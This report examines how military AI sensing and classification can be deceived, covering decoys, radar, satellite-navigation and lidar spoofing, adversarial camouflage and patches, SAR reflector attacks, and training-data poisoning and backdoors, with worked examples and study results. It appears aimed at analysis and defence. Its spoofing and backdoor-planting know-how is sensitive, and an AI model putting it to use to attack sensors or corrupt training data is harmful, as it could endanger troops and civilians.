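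Two papers from June 2026 go further in that direction, and both begin by accepting much of the sceptics' case. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) says many earlier patterns are conspicuous or use colours that are hard to produce with real pigments and textiles, so it calculates patterns from a fixed palette. *VFACamou* (2026) says most earlier studies ignored how scale and viewpoint change as a drone moves. It proposes clothing meant to deceive both human observers and detectors, and reports significantly lower detection rates on several models. If such patterns work outdoors, the cost argument weakens considerably. An army that prints camouflage anyway could print a calculated version for little extra, and would lose nothing if the enemy used human spotters. However, a pattern calculated on the army's own models might not work on the enemy's.

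Researchers have also begun testing models against ordinary camouflage that was not designed to fool AI. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected photographs of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, nets and multispectral covers. Most of the vehicles remained clearly visible because the photographs were taken close up and from the ground. The camouflage mainly hid the details that distinguish similar types, so a model may detect a vehicle but misidentify its type. The most useful test for settling the argument would compare a pattern designed to fool AI with an ordinary net on the same vehicle, filmed from the same aircraft. Hartnett and colleagues suggested a comparison of this kind in 2022.

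Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, finds that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that interference has graver consequences once forces depend on the software. AI can also make it easier to produce decoys, which are an ordinary form of deception. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes generative AI producing false radar, heat and sound signatures for other machines to process.

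### Aiming decoys at the whole chain

An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks draws on the second view to recommend building ordinary decoys but designing them with the enemy's software in mind. Its author served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in this recommendation. He argues that troops can no longer hide while moving under constant surveillance, so they should add false activity to what the enemy sees. Turner Shaw's *Train to Lie*, in Small Wars Journal (2026), had already made a similar case for small units. The newer article extends it from the section to the corps and treats the entire automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, and the speed at which it works, as the target.

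His best example involved no AI. In January 2025, nobody knew who held a trench that his side hoped to occupy, so he falsely claimed over the radio to be in it. Two minutes later, a drone camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out to check. His larger example is Operation Vivaldi in September 2026, when Ukraine's Third Army Corps used a strict information blackout, feints and false signatures before retaking the settlement of Nove. The corps commander called deception a key factor. But his troops had also struck Russian drone teams and jammed their drones, and the account comes from the winning side.

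The author acknowledges this gap, calling the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result" because outsiders can't see what an enemy's classifier decides. He expects a decoy either to create a false picture or, at worst, to use up analysts' attention or computing capacity before the system rejects it. The second outcome would achieve little if the software can reject a decoy in a fraction of a second without involving anyone. He also expects any success to be brief, because the enemy will retrain on confirmed fakes. RAND had noted the same drawback, since every decoy that Blue uncovers gives it another training example.

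A naval version of the idea depends less on what the enemy's software does. Keating's *Hedge with Non-Kinetic Defense* proposes that the U.S. Navy store radar reflectors, inflatable decoys and small jammers in peacetime and use them in a war with China. This equipment would give the Chinese weapons chain more objects to find and sort, and force it to fire more missiles for each real ship.

Whether a decoy pays for itself depends on what the enemy fires at it. The War on the Rocks author judges a decoy by whether the enemy spends more to engage it than it cost, and by whether it gives real troops more freedom to move. Russia's cheap decoy drones easily pass the first test when they draw expensive interceptor missiles. A high-end inflatable vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000, which can be worthwhile if it attracts a Javelin missile priced at $216,717. But small attack drones cost about $400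 each, excluding the sensor and explosive, so even a $10,000 inflatable would have to absorb 25 of them to cover its price. The author would like disposable emitters that cost a fraction of $400, but he knows of no documented case of their use.

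## Sensing: false signals to cameras, radar, lidar and navigation

A disposable emitter of that kind acts on the sensor, not on the software that interprets the readings. Those who think ordinary deception matters most regard this as electronic warfare, which is far older than AI and deceives anyone who relies on the signal. Those who think AI makes weapons easier to deceive can reply that a learned detector may accept a false signal that older processing would have rejected. A rough way to decide a particular case is to ask whether the deception would still work if a hand-written program, or a person looking at the same data, replaced the model.

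### How false signals enter each sensor

A camera measures the light falling on each pixel, up to a maximum. Dazzling a camera means shining a light at it that is bright enough to push many pixels to that maximum, so that part of the picture loses all detail. An attacker can also add false light, for example by projecting a shape onto a wall. Researchers had blinded the cameras of self-driving cars before Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on lidar in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. A person watching the video would notice the glare at once. Software may handle it worse, because a detector that finds nothing in the washed-out area reports no object, just as it would for an empty field. Unless someone has added a check for glare, the chain records that nothing is there.

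A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after a time t, the object is at a distance

R = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A jammer on the target can record the pulse and send back a copy. Each microsecond of added delay makes the false object appear 150 metres farther away. Radars also measure speed from the change in the echo's frequency, so a copy with a shifted frequency seems to come from something moving faster or slower. Several overlapping copies make an object look larger, and many separate ones create a crowd of false objects. (A copy that drifts slowly away from the real echo can also pull a tracker off its target.) *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) links the growing complexity of the signals around a radar to digital radio-frequency memory, the equipment that stores and replays pulses.

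Jammers tend to be more effective against radar at longer distances. A radar pulse travels out and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. The signal from a jammer transmitting at constant power travels only one way, so it weakens with the square. Doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its strength but the false signal only to a quarter.

The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, or MALD, imitates a whole aircraft by sending back altered copies of a radar's signal. It is a small jet-powered missile released by a larger aircraft ahead of an attack, and its manufacturer, Raytheon, is bringing it back into production, according to BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets*. Spreading the copies over a range of delays makes the decoy appear as long as a fighter. Other changes imitate the flicker that a jet engine's turning blades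 add to an echo, and the way the echo's strength varies as a large airframe moves, so the decoy gives a false identity as well as a false position. BGR bases this explanation on a Boeing patent for the underlying technique, because the decoy's own design is classified, and gives no figures for how often the imitation works. The method does not depend on whether a person or a model interprets the radar data. A model trained on the echoes of real fighters would probably rely on the same features, which a good imitation would supply.

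A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. For satellite i it measures

ρ(i) = d(i) + c × b

where d(i) is the true distance to the satellite and b is the error in the receiver's own clock. Four such measurements give the three coordinates and b. The genuine signals are very weak when they arrive, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with counterfeits. A timing change of one microsecond alters a measured distance by 300 metres, and a consistent set of changes produces a plausible position in the wrong place. Jamming leaves the receiver without a position, which a crew will notice, but successful spoofing leaves it with a wrong position that looks normal. Encryption makes military signals much harder to forge, though many small drones carry civilian receivers.

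A drone's navigation error carries over to every target it reports. If spoofing moves the drone's calculated position 400 metres east, the reported position of the launcher at the edge of the wood shifts with it. The no-strike list contains fixed coordinates, so the error could place the launcher on top of a protected building, or make a vehicle beside a school appear to be in open country. None of this involves machine learning, and gunners who received the same coordinates by radio would also miss.

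Civilian researchers have measured a similar effect on self-driving vehicles that find their position by matching laser scans to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that false laser returns shifted the estimated positions of real ground vehicles by more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, with all three matching methods tested. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where plentiful landmarks had often defeated earlier versions. It also proposes a defence that checks the estimated position against inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own movement and receive no outside signal an attacker could forge. The defence detected the attacks accurately and reduced the position error. The same check could expose false satellite signals on a drone, but inertial estimates lose accuracy over a long flight, so a spoofer who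 shifted the position slowly might go unnoticed.

### What learned lidar detectors accept

The best public evidence on how machine learning changes sensor deception comes from lidar, and nearly all of it concerns self-driving cars. Lidar fires laser pulses in many directions, times their reflections to measure distance, and turns the measurements into a cloud of points. An attacker who fires laser light back at the sensor can add points that form a false object, or overwrite the real reflections so that an object disappears.

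In 2019, Cao and colleagues tried to make Baidu's Apollo driving software report an obstacle about five metres ahead of the car. They first tried false patterns from earlier research, including a wall, at various angles and in various shapes, but the learned detector reported no obstacle. Their equipment could fill a strip only eight degrees wide, which was probably too narrow to resemble a nearby vehicle. They then used full knowledge of the model to calculate where to place the false lidar points. Standard optimisation succeeded 30 percent of the time, and a wider search for starting positions raised the rate to about 75 percent. The false obstacles caused an emergency stop and kept a car stuck at a traffic light, but only in Apollo's simulator.

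Such a forgery needed only 60 points, although a real car at that distance produces about 2,000. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explained that the detectors had learned to recognise cars hidden behind other cars, which also return few points. The detectors therefore accepted equally sparse "cars" directly ahead with nothing in the way, even though a real car there could not return so few points. An attacker could exploit this mistake without knowing anything about the model, and the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time across three detectors of different designs. By contrast, 20 forgeries calculated for one detector all failed when the team tried them on the other two.

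A simple physical check, which tested whether laser light had passed through the space the supposed car occupied, cut the attack's success rate to 5.5 percent. A redesigned detector that made better use of the sensor's view cut it to 2.3 percent. These results come from recorded road scans with false points added, so they measure the software's response, not how reliably someone could hit a moving sensor. Still, they support the claim that learned detectors can accept signals that a hand-built check would reject, and show that developers can add the check.

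### Newer sensors and moving cars

Better spoofing equipment soon made attackers less dependent on flaws in the detector. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars and were able to inject more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in earlier work. That many points can form a convincing object without exploiting such a flaw. But the team could choose the object's shape freely on only one lidar, an old model that almost all earlier research had used. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't predict where each false point will land. Removing real objects still worked on the newer sensors, because an attacker can do this by flooding the receiver with light. *You Can't See Me* (2022) had already described a removal attack that required no knowledge of the learned model.

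In tests published in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to hide a pedestrian from the lidar of a car approaching at up to 60 km/h (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). Researchers had previously tested these attacks at distances of up to 15 metres, on vehicles that were stationary or moving slowly. In the 2025 tests, a person drove the car along a flat, straight private road, and a roadside device began the attack from about 110 metres away. The team tested two newer lidars, one of which authenticates its own pulses. The table shows the results at 60 km/h and how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

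| Distance from car to pedestrian | Attack success, lidar without authentication | Missed with no attack | Attack success, lidar with authentication | Missed with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

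The attack on the lidar without authentication hid the pedestrian 96 percent of the time at 20 to 30 metres, close to the car's braking distance, where the detector otherwise never missed. The result for the lidar with authentication is harder to interpret. The attack was effective beyond 40 metres, but at 20 to 30 metres it succeeded 50 percent of the time, no more often than the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's signal. That may be right, but the two lidars also used different detectors, so the table can't show how much protection the authentication provided.

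The same team attacked a small self-driving vehicle fitted with an older lidar. At 5 km/h the vehicle drove into an inflatable car that it would normally have stopped for, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. Its detector used a fixed rule, not machine learning, to group nearby points into objects. The crash is therefore strong evidence that this kind of attack belongs to electronic warfare.

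Some methods don't require a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to disrupt five commercial lidars, and could hide an object from five metres away. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) created phantom obstacles and concealed real ones by redirecting the lidar's own beams with flat mirrors, which doesn't require calculating an attack on a model.

### Using learning to find the counterfeit

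The strongest argument for learned processing is its use in defence. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recover objects that an attacker had erased from the point cloud. A lidar normally keeps one of the strongest returns in each direction and discards the rest. During an attack, the discarded data usually still contains the real reflection, only weaker. The false light also produces the same pattern in all the receivers operating at that moment, while real reflections differ from one receiver to the next.

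Subtracting the shared pattern with a simple formula recovered at most 46 percent of the points in simulated attacks. The network recovered at least 82 percent when several receivers operated at once. The team then attacked a real lidar, which it had built with a manufacturer to preserve the full recording. Other vehicles were about 3 to 59 metres away. The network recovered 92 percent of the erased vehicles in static scenes and 73 percent while driving at up to 30.5 km/h, although it had been trained only on simulated attacks. Conventional filters, which work on the finished point cloud, could not reconstruct any objects.

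The network has practical limits for military use. It processed about 32 scans a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which would be hard to fit on a small drone. A version trained on one set of road scans recovered 90 percent of the points in similar scans but only 59 percent in scans from another collection.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose a defence that involves no learning. Their lidar chip is designed to send pulses in pairs, randomly varying the interval Δt between them and the ratio r of their strengths. It accepts a returning pair with interval Δt′ and ratio r′ only if

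|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are small tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and weaken by the same proportion, so the ratio survives the journey, and an attacker has to match two random values at once. With a pedestrian 40 metres away, the method preserved 73 percent of the points under attack, compared with none without it. But the experiment was indoors and covered one type of attack, and the team applied the check afterwards to recorded data. An attacker who relayed the lidar's own pulses would require a further defence.

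Radar researchers are also training neural networks to recognise deception. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design* reports that such networks have identified types of jamming. *AWSPNet* (2025) proposes one network to recognise targets and suppress jamming, and *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) surveys the wider range of defences. Learning may help because digital memory stores a rounded version of the pulse, so its copies may contain small errors that a real echo lacks. A network could learn to find errors too faint for anyone to write a rule about.

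*AWSPNet* also notes that new kinds of deceptive jamming keep appearing. A network limited to known types would have to mislabel an unfamiliar one, so some researchers work on "open-set" recognition, which allows the answer "none of these". A jammer could respond by shaping its copies of the radar signal until the network classified them as real echoes, which would make the signal an adversarial example. In combat, the jammer would probably have to rely on transfer, since it could not see the output of the enemy radar's network. There is much less evidence on such attacks than on attacks against lidar.

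Adapting quickly may help either side more than any single technique. Zhang and colleagues draw this lesson from radar in the Second World War, when the advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice that the enemy had defeated one of its devices and to replace it. They estimate that a finished software update could reach AI systems within hours, although developing it might take days or weeks. Sensor weaknesses can take longer to fix. The network that recovers erased vehicles needs a lidar that keeps data most lidars discard, and the paired-pulse defence needs a new chip.

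### Beyond a hundred metres

The road tests at 110 metres are still short-range by military standards. *SoK* (2022), a survey of spoofing attacks on robotic vehicles, says that the lidar's range limits how far away a laser attack can work, commonly to 100 metres. Longer-range lidars exist, but aiming gets harder with distance. An aiming error of a tenth of a degree misses by about 17 centimetres at 100 metres and by 1.7 metres at a kilometre. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) says that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving platforms because it requires precise aiming, exact timing and continuous contact. The 2025 tests overcame much of this difficulty on a flat road, where the target lidar stayed at a constant height and the device only had to turn sideways. A drone that climbs and banks would be a much harder target.

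Even a successful attack on the lidar may not deceive the whole vehicle. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, hiding an object leads to a collision when the attack is nearly continuous, the object is close and the car gives its lidar more weight than its other sensors. A drone that relies mainly on a camera would not meet the last condition.

There is little doubt that false signals can work against radar and satellite navigation over long distances. It is uncertain whether learned processing accepts more or fewer of them than conventional processing. Testing this would require sending the same false echoes to a conventional radar processor and a learned one, at the distances where air defences operate, and counting how many each accepted. Any air force that has done this has good reason to keep the results secret.

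## Classification: making a target look like something else

A classifier can receive a sharp, accurate picture of a launcher and still label it a cargo truck. An attacker can cause this error by changing how the launcher looks or, months earlier, what the model learns. Changing the launcher's appearance works very well on stored images, but is much less certain to work on a real vehicle seen from changing heights and angles.

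### How an adversarial example arises

Much of the field's mathematics still starts from the version of the attacker's problem that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, write it as

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| x | The original image, as a list of pixel brightnesses |
| y | The correct label, here "launcher" |
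| f | The trained model |
| δ | The attacker's change, one number for each pixel |
| L | The loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is |
| ‖δ‖∞ | The largest change to any single pixel |
| ε | The limit on that change |

Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce L, whereas an attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the image to increase L. The attacker usually calculates which direction of change in each pixel would raise L, changes the pixels slightly, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats. An attacker without access to the model does this on a substitute and relies on the effect transferring to the real one.

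A classifier simple enough to check by hand shows why tiny changes can be enough. It takes a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies every brightness by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + … + w(10,000)x(10,000)

A positive s means "launcher" and a negative s means "cargo truck". Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that a picture of a launcher scores 1.5. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. Darkening a pixel with a positive weight lowers the score by 0.0002, and so does brightening a pixel with a negative weight. One such change is negligible, but together they lower the score by

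10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2

The new score is −0.5, so the classifier labels the launcher a cargo truck. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.02, because they mostly cancel out. The attacker's changes are a hundred times more effective because they all push the score in the same direction. Deep networks are much more complicated, but many respond to small changes in a similar enough way for the same arithmetic to apply.

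An adversarial patch alters fewer pixels by larger amounts. In the toy classifier, changing 400 pixels by 0.5 each also lowers the score by 2, although the patch covers only 4 percent of the picture. A person would easily see the patch but might not know what it was for.

### One pattern, many views

On a real vehicle the attacker controls the paint, and the camera's position decides which pixels the paint affects. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, a bright spot meant for a negative weight may land on a positive one and raise the score. From farther away, several spots merge into a single pixel, where light and dark average out. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern that works on average:

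maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x, δ)), y)

Each t is one possible view, with its own height, angle, lighting and printing errors. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. It weakens the pattern because a colour that helps from above may do nothing from the side, or even make the vehicle easier to recognise. In this invented example, the launcher scores 1.5 from every direction, so a pattern must lower the score by more than 1.5 to succeed.

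| View | Change in score, pattern made for the overhead view | Change in score, pattern made for all three views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overhead | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| Front | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Side | +0.3 | −1.2 |

The overhead pattern works by a wide margin from above but fails from every other direction. The general pattern works from two directions, though the margin is so small that dust or a shadow could make it fail.

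*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this disadvantage in simulated aerial pictures of vehicles with a decal on top. Its main target was a segmentation model, which decides whether each pixel belongs to a vehicle. For 24 pictures taken from almost directly overhead, it compared decals calculated for one picture with decals that had to work for every vehicle and view.

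| Decal | Success when made for one picture | Success when made for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any colours | 100% | 58% |
| Printable design | 100% | 42% |

The 100 percent figures are an upper bound, since nobody can repaint a vehicle for each frame of a video. On the full set of test pictures, which included more slanting views, the general decals succeeded 27 percent of the time with any colours and 13 percent in the printable design. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8 percent of the time, so most of the printable decal's success may have come from covering part of the vehicle.

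Some objects keep a false label as they turn. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) describes a turtle that MIT researchers 3D-printed. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with high confidence, even when the researchers rotated it and flipped it over. The attack worked on a physical object and produced a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. But a turtle held up to a camera fills far more of the picture than a truck seen from a drone. The article also includes a fictional story in which sentry guns shoot villagers carrying such turtles.

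### Vehicles in visible and infrared images

Camouflage covering a whole vehicle gives an attacker more surface to work with than a patch and is visible from every side. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), researchers developed the first adversarial vehicle camouflage in a simulator. They trained a network to predict how well a detector would recognise a vehicle in a given pattern, then searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. Such camouflage is still tested mainly in simulation, usually on civilian cars.

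*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that, in those simulations, all the camouflage methods it compared did fairly well from the front, rear and above, but most earlier ones did much worse from the side at ground level. A pattern can therefore do well on average and still barely work from one direction.

Distance can weaken the effect of camouflage, but it can also make vehicles harder to detect with or without it. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), a simulated study of self-driving cars, the detector at first did better against camouflaged vehicles as they moved away, because the fine detail of the pattern blurred. Farther out, it did worse again because it struggled at that range even without camouflage. Missed detections at long range are therefore weak evidence that camouflage works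 unless the test includes the same vehicle without it.

Many experiments described as physical use scale models. *R-PGA* (2026) and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) both tested printed patterns on 1:24 model cars. The closest military equivalent is Yu and Chopra's 2022 technical note for the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center. They trained a classifier on pictures of the Bradley fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier, using 1:35-scale plastic models, then altered the models' appearance and photographed them with a smartphone. The changes made the classifier less accurate, but Yu and Chopra call the work an initial foray.

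A 1:35 scale model photographed from two metres appears the same size as the real vehicle photographed from 70 metres. However, the test leaves out the effects of 70 metres of haze and of a camera shaking on a drone. Success on a model shows that a pattern still works after being printed and photographed through a real lens, but not that it would work on a battlefield.

Some papers leave even more of the physical problem unsolved. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its camouflage transfers to the physical world, but its method edits a flat picture and doesn't model the vehicle's shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* is meant for defence users but explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth.

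The strongest physical evidence for patches comes from tests on full-size civilian cars. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compared patches on the roof with strips laid around the car, using a detector that the attacker knew completely. On stored images, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 86 percent on average and the roof patch cut it by 73 percent, but outdoors the roof patch did better.

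| Outdoor test | Roof patch: confidence left, as a share of normal | Strips: confidence left, as a share of normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Street, from about 40 m up | 20–34% | 43–75% |
| Car park, from about 60 m up | 21–75% | Not reported |

The paper attributes this to the roof patch moving with the car, while strips on the ground depend on precise alignment. That seems reasonable, and it means someone relying on a digital test can choose the wrong design as well as overestimate its effect. The outdoor figures may be older than the paper's 2026 date suggests, because it credits them to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues.

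Those outdoor figures measure the detector's confidence, not how many cars it missed. If a detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9, cutting it to 20 percent of that leaves 0.18, which most systems would discard. Cutting it to 75 percent leaves 0.68, and the car would probably still appear on the operator's screen. The outdoor tests also used bare cars as the baseline. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29 percent, so some of the outdoor effect probably came from covering the roof, whatever the pattern.

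It is unclear whether designing the patches for bad weather made them stronger, because two measures of their effect conflict. On the stored images, patches designed to work through simulated fog, rain and snow reduced the detector's confidence less than the other patches did, by 54 percent instead of 73 for the roof patch. The paper concludes that designing for weather doesn't help, but its results also show that the detector's overall accuracy was slightly lower against the weather-designed patches in all three arrangements tested.

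Shrestha and colleagues found that the attack's success fell steeply with camera height in their simulation. This table shows the printable decal's success against the segmentation model they had calculated it for, with the camera pointing almost straight down.

| Simulated height | Success |
| --- | --- |
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Across all heights, the success rate also fell as the camera tilted, from 29 percent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day made much less difference. The successes were often partial. In the team's illustrated examples, the model still marked part of the vehicle, but the marked area shrank or broke into pieces.

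The decal did worse against detectors, never beating an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points. Against segmentation models that the team hadn't used to design it, its success ranged from 2 to 78 percent, so an attacker who tested it on the wrong substitute model could badly misjudge how well it would work.

These simulated results seem to conflict with the outdoor tests, in which a roof patch still reduced confidence from about 60 metres. The two studies used different models, patches and measures, which may explain much of the difference. Height matters mainly because it leaves fewer pixels on the vehicle. A longer lens restores those pixels and the fine detail of the attacker's pattern, so the 50-metre limit applies only to a particular camera. RAND's Jeep test, in which Zhang and colleagues saw no effect above about 100 feet, has the same limitation.

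Shrestha and colleagues then printed their decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. In 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, it never worked. That sounds decisive, but the sample was small. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is

(1 − p)^21

which falls to 5 percent only when p reaches 0.133. The simulation had predicted a rate of 0.121, so the test could not show whether the physical decal did worse than the simulated one. The team warns against citing the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

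An infrared camera records a surface's heat, so a pattern in coloured inks may hardly show. In two experiments cited by *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), researchers instead tried to hide pedestrians from infrared detectors with special clothing and small bulbs. A vehicle with a hot engine gives off far more heat than a person, and these experiments do not show whether similar methods would hide a vehicle.

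### Military vehicles and ships in radar images

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that people find synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images hard to read, so armies are likely to rely on software to interpret them. This helps an attacker, because a deception has less need to look natural. But the attacker has to change the radar echoes, which paint barely affects.

Corner reflectors can cheaply make a target look like something else to radar, but each one is bright from some directions and almost invisible from others. Earlier studies avoided the problem by assuming that the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption. They calculated how reflectors on and around a vehicle would look from many directions and added the echoes to real radar images from MSTAR, a public collection that DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory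 created in the 1990s. Their classifier was 99.6 percent accurate before the attack.

Two attacks published in 2026 change the image in other ways. *SRAW-Attack* warps it slightly, mostly in the background. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) darken part of a ship's bright echo to confuse a detector. In every test in the table, the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

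| Attack | Type of test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflectors, radar direction unknown | Simulated | 69% of vehicles misclassified |
| Same number of reflectors, placed at random | Simulated | 7% misclassified |
| One reflector, direction known to within 45 degrees | Simulated | 47% misclassified |
| One reflector, direction known exactly | Simulated | Up to 99% misclassified |
| Warping | Digital | 79% misclassified, on average over eight classifiers |
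| Attenuation patch | Digital | Missed ships rise from 4% to 41% |

The most informative result in the reflector study is that randomly placed reflectors had little effect on the classifier, which shows that the attack's success depended mostly on calculating where to put them. The 99 percent result is much weaker evidence, because the team tested the attack on the same image it had used to calculate the reflector's position. Doubling the number of reflectors raised the success rate to 82 percent when the direction was unknown, but more reflectors are easier to notice.

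The simulation probably overstates how well the attack would work, because it ignored radar shadows and echoes between the vehicle and the reflectors, and assumed that the reflectors were placed exactly. The reflectors would also need to be readjusted after the vehicle moved. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack of this kind on a SAR system. In RAND's simulation, the reflectors lost almost all their effect after the team retrained its detector.

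Misclassification rates also overstate how well these attacks would protect a vehicle in battle. Eight of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR are fighting vehicles, and the reflector and warping studies count any wrong label as a success. A T-72 tank labeled as a T-62 therefore counts as a success, even though a missile may still be fired at it. To protect the tank, the attack would have to produce a harmless label, such as MSTAR's truck or bulldozer, and the published rates don't show how often that happened.

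The warping attack works partly because classifiers rely so heavily on the ground around the vehicle. Since all the MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show one physical scene from different angles, a model can score well by recognising the field as well as the tank. A military classifier trained on many locations might not have this weakness, so a success rate measured on MSTAR may not apply to it.

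Either 2026 attack would be difficult to build in the physical world. *SRAW-Attack* says that physically bending the radar image remains challenging and suggests deceptive jamming as a possible route. For the ship attack, the team envisages a jammer whose signal combines with the ship's echo to darken it. Added signals usually brighten a radar image, so the jammer would have to cancel the echo very precisely. In its digital comparison, the team placed its own patch using the ship's known position but placed the rival patches at random, so some of the new method's advantage may have come from better placement.

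### Poisoning and backdoors

Crude poisoning, such as swapping labels at random, makes a classifier generally less accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test has a fair chance of revealing it. A backdoor is harder to find because it reduces accuracy only when the trigger appears.

The toy classifier shows how a model learns a trigger. Give it one more input, z, which is 1 if a certain symbol appears on the vehicle and 0 if it doesn't, with a weight v:

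s = (score from the pixels) + v × z

The attacker slips some pictures of launchers into the training set, each showing the symbol and labelled "cargo truck". Apart from the symbol, these launchers look like all the others, so training can fit both groups only by making v strongly negative, say −4. A launcher with the symbol then scores 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, which means "cargo truck", while a launcher without it still scores 1.5.

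Normal testing misses this because it measures accuracy on ordinary pictures. If none of them carries the symbol, z is always zero and the extra weight has no effect. If the test pictures come from the same corrupted collection, the result can be even more misleading, because launchers with the symbol are falsely labeled there too and the model's wrong answer counts as correct.

Testers can't try every possible trigger because there are far too many. An eight-by-eight grid of black and white squares allows 2^64 patterns, or about 18 billion billion. A model may respond to near matches, which would shorten the search, but testers still wouldn't know the trigger's shape, colour or position. Reading the weights wouldn't help much either, because a deep network spreads its response to the trigger over many of them.

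In principle, a backdoor also avoids the main weakness of adversarial patches, which is that they rely on fine detail that happens to confuse an existing model. An attacker who poisons the training data can instead teach the model to respond to a large, simple trigger that a camera can see from far away. The trigger would still have to work when muddy or seen from an awkward angle, and the attacker would need access to the training data long before the battle.

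Anyone can download the public datasets used in this research and train a substitute model on them for designing attacks. The detector in the outdoor car tests was trained first on COCO, a large public collection of everyday pictures, and then on a public set of overhead car images. Lemeire and colleagues write that labelled radar images are scarce because they are expensive to collect and many are secret, which helps explain why so many researchers still use the public MSTAR dataset. Corrupting these datasets is much harder, particularly when old copies exist for comparison, and none of these studies suggests that anyone has done so. A dataset that keeps adding pictures from the internet would be easier to corrupt.

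An attacker can also corrupt training data through outside labelling, without changing any images. Suppose a contractor labels 100,000 images and a dishonest employee mislabels 500 of them, all showing the same symbol. An inspector who checks 200 images at random has a 37 percent chance of finding none of the false labels (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37). Finding one or two might not raise suspicion, since honest labellers also make mistakes. AFCEA's *Cracking the Code on Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article about work at the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that corrupted inputs in a dataset often enter a model undetected.

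The demonstrated cases are civilian. The Lieber Institute's article on countermeasures mentions models that misread a seven as an eight and programming assistants that recommend insecure code. Its military example, in which poisoning makes a tank identify friendly tanks as enemies, is hypothetical.

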